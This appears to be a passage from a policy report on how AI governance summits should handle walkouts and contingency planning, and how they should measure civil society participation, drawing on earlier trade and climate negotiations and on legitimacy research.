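A dispute about procedure may take only a few hours to resolve. On 14 December 2009, African delegations in Copenhagen stopped cooperating because they thought the hosts were neglecting the Kyoto Protocol. The chair suspended much of the work, ministers consulted, and negotiations resumed that day. Continuing without a bloc of that size would have confirmed its complaint. If a single government leaves and others can fill its role, the chair can reasonably continue, provided that government still receives every draft and can return without having to apologise.

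India's threat to leave Doha shows how other participants can bring a government back into talks, and the problems this may cause later. Cooper and Winestock describe how a small group of ministers took the Indian minister, Murasoli Maran, into a private room on the last afternoon. Kenya's minister accused him of putting the agreement on medicines at risk, which was harder to dismiss than the same complaint from a rich country. Maran telephoned New Delhi, and less than four hours after the meeting began he announced India's support. He could tell voters that he had delayed the investment talks. But the unclear wording that made this possible also contributed to the failure of the Cancún conference two years later. Both sides should therefore agree on a written note explaining what a face-saving formula means.

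Campaigners usually have no vote to withhold, so they walk out to protest publicly rather than to block a decision. About 800 people from environmental groups, unions and other organisations left the Warsaw climate conference on 21 November 2013 in protest at its slow progress and the influence of polluting companies. They promised to return the next year, and did. The negotiators finished without them, so the campaigners gained publicity but lost two days of access. If campaigners walk out of an AI summit, the hosts should continue the talks, keep the campaigners' badges valid and offer them a meeting with the chair. The hosts should not give the empty seats to friendlier groups.

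### Could the AI summits recover?

If leaders could not meet, governments could still endorse a voluntary declaration by email, but continuing a negotiation would be hard because the AI summit series has no permanent delegations, standing chair or lasting secretariat. If Switzerland had to abandon the Geneva summit, nobody would have clear authority to move it, keep the draft or convene governments before the next host took over. Hosts have already been announced through 2028, which makes a handover easier, but a summit two years later would be a poor substitute for reconvening within a month.

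Some related work would continue, because the International AI Safety Report can be published without a summit and the UN's dialogue has its own mandate. Governments would have to agree before either process could take over an unfinished summit text, and reaching that agreement might take months.

Switzerland could fill most of these gaps by the end of March 2027. It could ask India and the 2028 host to join it on a committee with the power to relocate or postpone the summit. Each government would name an official who can keep negotiating afterwards, and the present chair would stay in charge until a successor takes over. During the summit, a small secretariat would send every delegation the latest text each evening, with the agreed passages marked.

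The three hosts could then agree on responses in advance:

| What goes wrong | What the hosts do |
|---|---|
| Delegates lose a day | Work in a second building, and postpone the least urgent disputes |
| The venue becomes unusable | Move within Switzerland, so that visas remain valid |
| The summit cannot take place | Suspend it, hold online briefings, and meet within three months |
| Switzerland can no longer host | Move within the region if possible, with at least 60 days' notice and help with rebooking |
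| A government essential to the agreement leaves | Stop work on the final text, continue technical talks, and send the chair to its capital |
| Civil society groups leave | Continue, keep their access open and publish a reply to their complaint |

The chair should know before the meeting which disputed passages can wait if the talks lose a day. Suppose delegates have four eight-hour days to settle 20 passages, at 90 minutes each. They need 30 of their 32 hours. If they lose a day, they have 24 hours, which is enough for only 16 passages, so four would have to wait.

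## Checking whether participation and openness worked

An organiser has to decide what participation and openness were for before measuring whether they worked, because a summit can achieve one aim and miss the rest. Hosts tend to judge a summit by attendance because it is easy to count, but a figure such as New Delhi's 600,000 visitors doesn't show who influenced the result.

| Aim | What would show it | How the result can mislead |
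|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | Independent experts find fewer loopholes in the final text than in the first draft | Voters may dislike a technically better rule |
| Public acceptance | Polls in several countries, before and after | People may be following a politician they trust |
| Ratification | Share of signatories whose parliaments approve within two years | A weak treaty is easier to ratify |
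| Compliance | Inspection results | Governments easily obey rules that ask for little |
| Less disruption | Hours lost to blockades and walkouts | A ban on protest has the same effect |
| Fair treatment | Whether the people affected had a real chance to put their case | It may change nothing else |

Unlike the other aims, fair treatment needs no further result to justify it. A translator displaced by AI has a claim to be heard even if her evidence changes no votes. But a host who opened the talks to win over parliaments has to check what the parliaments did.

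### Why open and closed forums are hard to compare

Forums often open up because they are already under attack, so comparing them with closed forums could wrongly suggest that openness causes protest. The European Commission published its transatlantic trade proposals after the campaign against them had gained support, and the WTO relaxed its document rules after the Seattle protests.

That pattern is less general than the famous cases suggest. *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) collected the formal rules on access for outsiders, including companies as well as campaign groups, at 298 bodies in 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. It scored each arrangement from 0 to 4 for how much outsiders may do and from 0 to 4 for how many kinds of outsider qualify, added the two scores, and multiplied the sum by weights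 for permanence and legal basis. A body's overall score is the average of its arrangements' scores. For example, the right of accredited NGOs to make statements at the UN's Economic and Social Council scores (3 + 2) × 1 × 1 = 5, while an NGO programme alongside the annual meetings of the Asian Development Bank's governors scores (2 + 2) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.

Outsiders' access to international organisations was limited until 1990 and then grew quickly. Newspaper reports of protest against these organisations peaked around 2000, about ten years after that growth began. Protest against an organisation did not predict how open it was after 1990. Over the whole period, protest against other, similar organisations had a small effect, so some may have opened up as a precaution. Better predictors of access were how democratic the member governments were and whether outsiders could help with the work,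 for instance by reporting governments that broke the rules. Tallberg and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overrated public pressure because they mostly studied the UN, the EU and the big economic organisations, where that pressure mattered most.

Case comparisons can therefore mislead in either direction. Openness may look harmful in trade because it came at the same time as the trouble, and helpful elsewhere because democracies both favour it and ratify more treaties. The most discouraging result for AI safety negotiations is that security bodies were much more closed than others, even after controlling for the other factors in the study.

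### Access and ratification

The best evidence on ratification comes from environmental treaties. *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer, 2020) covers 154 countries and 178 agreements from 1950 to 2011. A country's chance of ratifying a treaty in any given year was about three percentage points higher if the treaty let non-state actors into its members' regular meetings, after allowing for other features of the treaty and the country. Financial or technical help for developing countries had about twice that effect. In the consultation for the UN's AI dialogue, governments put such help first.

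Three points a year add up to at most 15 over five years. Koubi and colleagues also mention a five-year difference of about 30 points, but that compares the strongest access in their data with the weakest.

Ratification was more likely when a treaty gave many kinds of groups permanent access. Giving those groups stronger participation rights made no clear difference. This is encouraging for organisers when governments will let such groups observe but not vote.

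The study has an important limit for anyone planning a negotiation, because it measured access to the meetings a treaty sets up for later, not to the talks that produced the treaty. Governments may also be more willing to promise access in treaties they already find easy to accept. Pressure at home can matter too. *Advocacy Under Authoritarianism* (2025) finds that Southeast Asian states with stronger civil society ratify environmental treaties faster.

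There is less evidence on compliance. Tallberg and colleagues found that organisations gave outsiders more access where governments had strong incentives to cheat. This suggests that organisations expect outsiders to help catch violations, but it does not show that violations became rarer.

### Procedure and public approval

Experiments avoid the problem of forums opening up when they are under attack, because researchers randomly assign who hears about which procedure. *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three experiments on the climate talks, with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) describes these experiments.

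In the first experiment, participants chose a five-person delegation for their country, and most picked officials and civil society representatives in roughly equal numbers. In the second, one group saw a delegation of officials only, and another saw one that also included members of an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for transparency, representation and likely effectiveness. In the third, participants rated a delegation and then learned that civil society would leave or join it from the following year. Ratings fell steeply when civil society left and rose substantially when it joined.

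People seem to care more about changes in access than about the level of access. Koubi and colleagues cite a later experiment in China with a similar result. The reaction is probably weaker outside an experiment, because participants who answer the same questions twice can guess what the researchers are interested in, and most voters never learn who sits on a delegation. Even so, a host should be wary of offering a right that it may have to withdraw. If the Geneva organisers let campaigners watch the drafting in April and shut them out in June, the campaigners will publicise it.

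Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, used larger and more representative samples: about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read one favourable sentence about an organisation, such as that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. Everyone then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. These are the average gains over people who had read nothing:

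| Theme of the sentence | Gain in confidence |
|---|---|
| Strengthens democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Decides efficiently | 0.46 |
| Meets in public | 0.43 |
| Distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| Solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| Gives countries an equal say | 0.26 |

Openness raised confidence by less than half a point, about as much as efficiency did. Respondents weren't told that campaigners or affected groups had taken part, so the experiment tested transparency but not participation. Five of the six sentences affected confidence in the International Monetary Fund, two in the UN's work on security, and none in its work on climate change. One of the explanations Dellmuth and colleagues suggest for this difference is that people expect more of an organisation that can make binding decisions. If so, procedure may matter more for an AI treaty than for a summit declaration.

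Public approval of a summit can also depend on what politicians say about it, as well as on its procedures. *Legitimacy Politics* reviews evidence that citizens change their opinion of an international organisation when elites publicly praise or criticise it. If a poll finds that approval of the Geneva summit fell after a party leader attacked it, that result cannot show that the summit's procedures were at fault.

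The strongest recent study on AI itself is about the content of rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals. A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. This effect was roughly four times that of choosing government over company control, or international over national rules. International rules most need China and the United States, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

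Well-educated, well-paid people in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Most delegates and company representatives belong to that group, so a summit that hears only from them may underestimate how much the public wants safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary who took part in writing the rules or whether anyone could read the drafts. A host could pay for an experiment that varies these things. All respondents would see the same treaty on inspecting AI models, but half would also read that affected groups had commented on the drafts and received replies. With 1,000 people in each half, the experiment would reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points in support.

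### What the participants think

In *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?*, Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015) report a large survey of stakeholder organisations whose involvement in international bodies varied widely. Greater involvement did not make the organisations see those bodies as more democratically legitimate. *The stakeholder model paradox* (2018) cites recent studies with the same result.

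This finding gives little support to the hope that admitting critics will turn them into supporters. Perhaps groups that attend see more clearly how little they can change, or perhaps the most dissatisfied groups try hardest to get in. A survey taken at one time cannot easily distinguish between these explanations. An organiser could survey the same groups before they apply and again after the meeting, including those it turned down.

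### Five measures for an organiser

The organiser should collect the data during the meeting, because few people will remember afterwards who spoke for how long. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking time | A group's minutes ÷ all minutes in sessions that discussed the text | 54 of 900 = 6% |
| Proposals answered | Proposals with a published, reasoned reply ÷ all distinct proposals | 84 of 120 = 70% |
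| Changes from outsiders | Changes of substance traceable to an outside proposal ÷ all changes of substance | 9 of 60 = 15% |
| People kept away | Accepted participants who could not come for lack of a visa or money ÷ all accepted participants | 36 of 240 = 15% |
| Commitments kept | Commitments fully carried out after a year ÷ all those due by then | 7 of 20 = 35% |

Overall averages can hide the exclusion of particular groups. Suppose 36 of the 240 accepted participants had to stay at home. If 140 of the 240 came from Europe and North America, and only three of those stayed at home, then 33 of the other 100 did. Speaking time needs a similar breakdown, because a campaigner may get 20 minutes on a public stage and none with the drafters. The organiser should also report companies separately from other outsiders, or nine changes requested by industry would look like a success for civil society.

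The hardest thing to measure is whether a change in the text came from a participant's proposal. A change should count only if the proposal arrived before it, no earlier government draft contained the idea, and a drafter confirms where it came from. Even then, two groups may have suggested the same thing. The method also requires successive published drafts, which most summits lack, though the EU's code of practice had them.

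A host could improve its scores by accepting spelling corrections or by making only easy promises. Someone independent should therefore do the counting, using a list of commitments and a rule for partial success that the host publishes in advance. This approach would avoid the problem with the 55% count from Paris.

### Trying them on the UN Dialogue and the AI summits

The UN's Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 left better records than most meetings, but they support only part of this exercise. The UN published the delegations' written statements, which EJIL: Talk! used to compare their positions. Counting the words in these statements would show roughly how much each bloc contributed, but not who dominated the live discussion.

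The share of proposals answered can't be calculated. The published submissions show what was proposed, but the UN's analysis does not reply to each one, so there is no count of those answered. There was also no negotiated text in which to trace changes. A researcher could look for ideas from the submissions in the co-chairs' summary, but with 1,500 submissions, almost any idea in the summary will match at least one.

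The records allow an indirect check on whether visas and money kept people from attending. More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. If those regions had a much smaller share of the people who travelled to Geneva, it would be worth asking groups there whether they had tried to come.

The Dialogue made no binding commitments, so its follow-through has to be judged by other measures. Before the Dialogue met, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, proposed checking whether it set up a few priority workstreams with named leaders from different regions, a reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. These are good tests because anyone can check them at the next meeting. Bąk and colleagues also wanted reviewers to ask whether the groups' knowledge had shaped the conclusions, which is much harder to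 establish.

The AI summits are easier to judge on their commitments, at least where those had deadlines. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit the following February. At least ten (63%) did, counting a draft from xAI. Excluding the draft lowers the figure to 56%, so evaluators have to decide how to treat partial success before they count. Neither figure shows whether the companies follow their frameworks.

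The nearest substitute for a measure of speaking time in New Delhi is the share of public events that each sector organised, which leaves out the leaders' closed sessions.

A host government's record at home may help predict how open its summit will be. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) includes an indicator of whether governments have mechanisms for involving civil society organisations in AI policy. But a government that consults at home may still run a closed summit, particularly if its guests insist on one.

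### Recognising token participation

Participation is token when a host wants the appearance of having listened but gives nobody a chance to affect the result. Several signs are visible before the meeting ends:

- The invitations go out after the drafters have stopped changing the text.
- The host alone decides who speaks for the affected groups.
- Campaigners appear on panels but never meet a drafter.
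- Their access ends on the day the leaders arrive.
- The official response thanks everyone and discusses no particular proposal.

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a small room or a late decision by a government. A fairer test is to draw 20 outside proposals at random after the meeting and check whether each one reached someone who could change the text while the point was still open, and whether that person recorded a reason for accepting or rejecting it. If most of the 20 never reached such a person in time, the participation was token, however many people attended.

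A host that rejects all 20 outside proposals for good reasons passes this check, because a fair hearing does not entitle anyone to have their proposal accepted. But if the host has rejected every outside proposal at three meetings in a row, its reasons deserve a closer look.

Defenders of limited access reply that even groups in a weak position can trade what they know for influence. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, surveyed more than 400 NGOs active in five organisations and interviewed officials. They conclude that exchanging information for access increases an NGO's influence. The survey relies heavily on the NGOs' own accounts, and some may have overstated their success. A summary in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How to be heard as a small fish in a big pond* (2016) adds that NGOs have the most influence early in a decision.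 An observer's seat early in the process may therefore give a group more influence than a speaking slot near the end.

This reply gives a well-informed group a good reason to accept a modest role. It is a weaker reason for people who don't know which of their experiences a delegate would find useful. A testing laboratory can bring a paper on the exact clause under discussion, but a content moderator may have seen a safety filter fail every day for a year without knowing that anyone is negotiating about it. Organisers who want her information have to contact her first.
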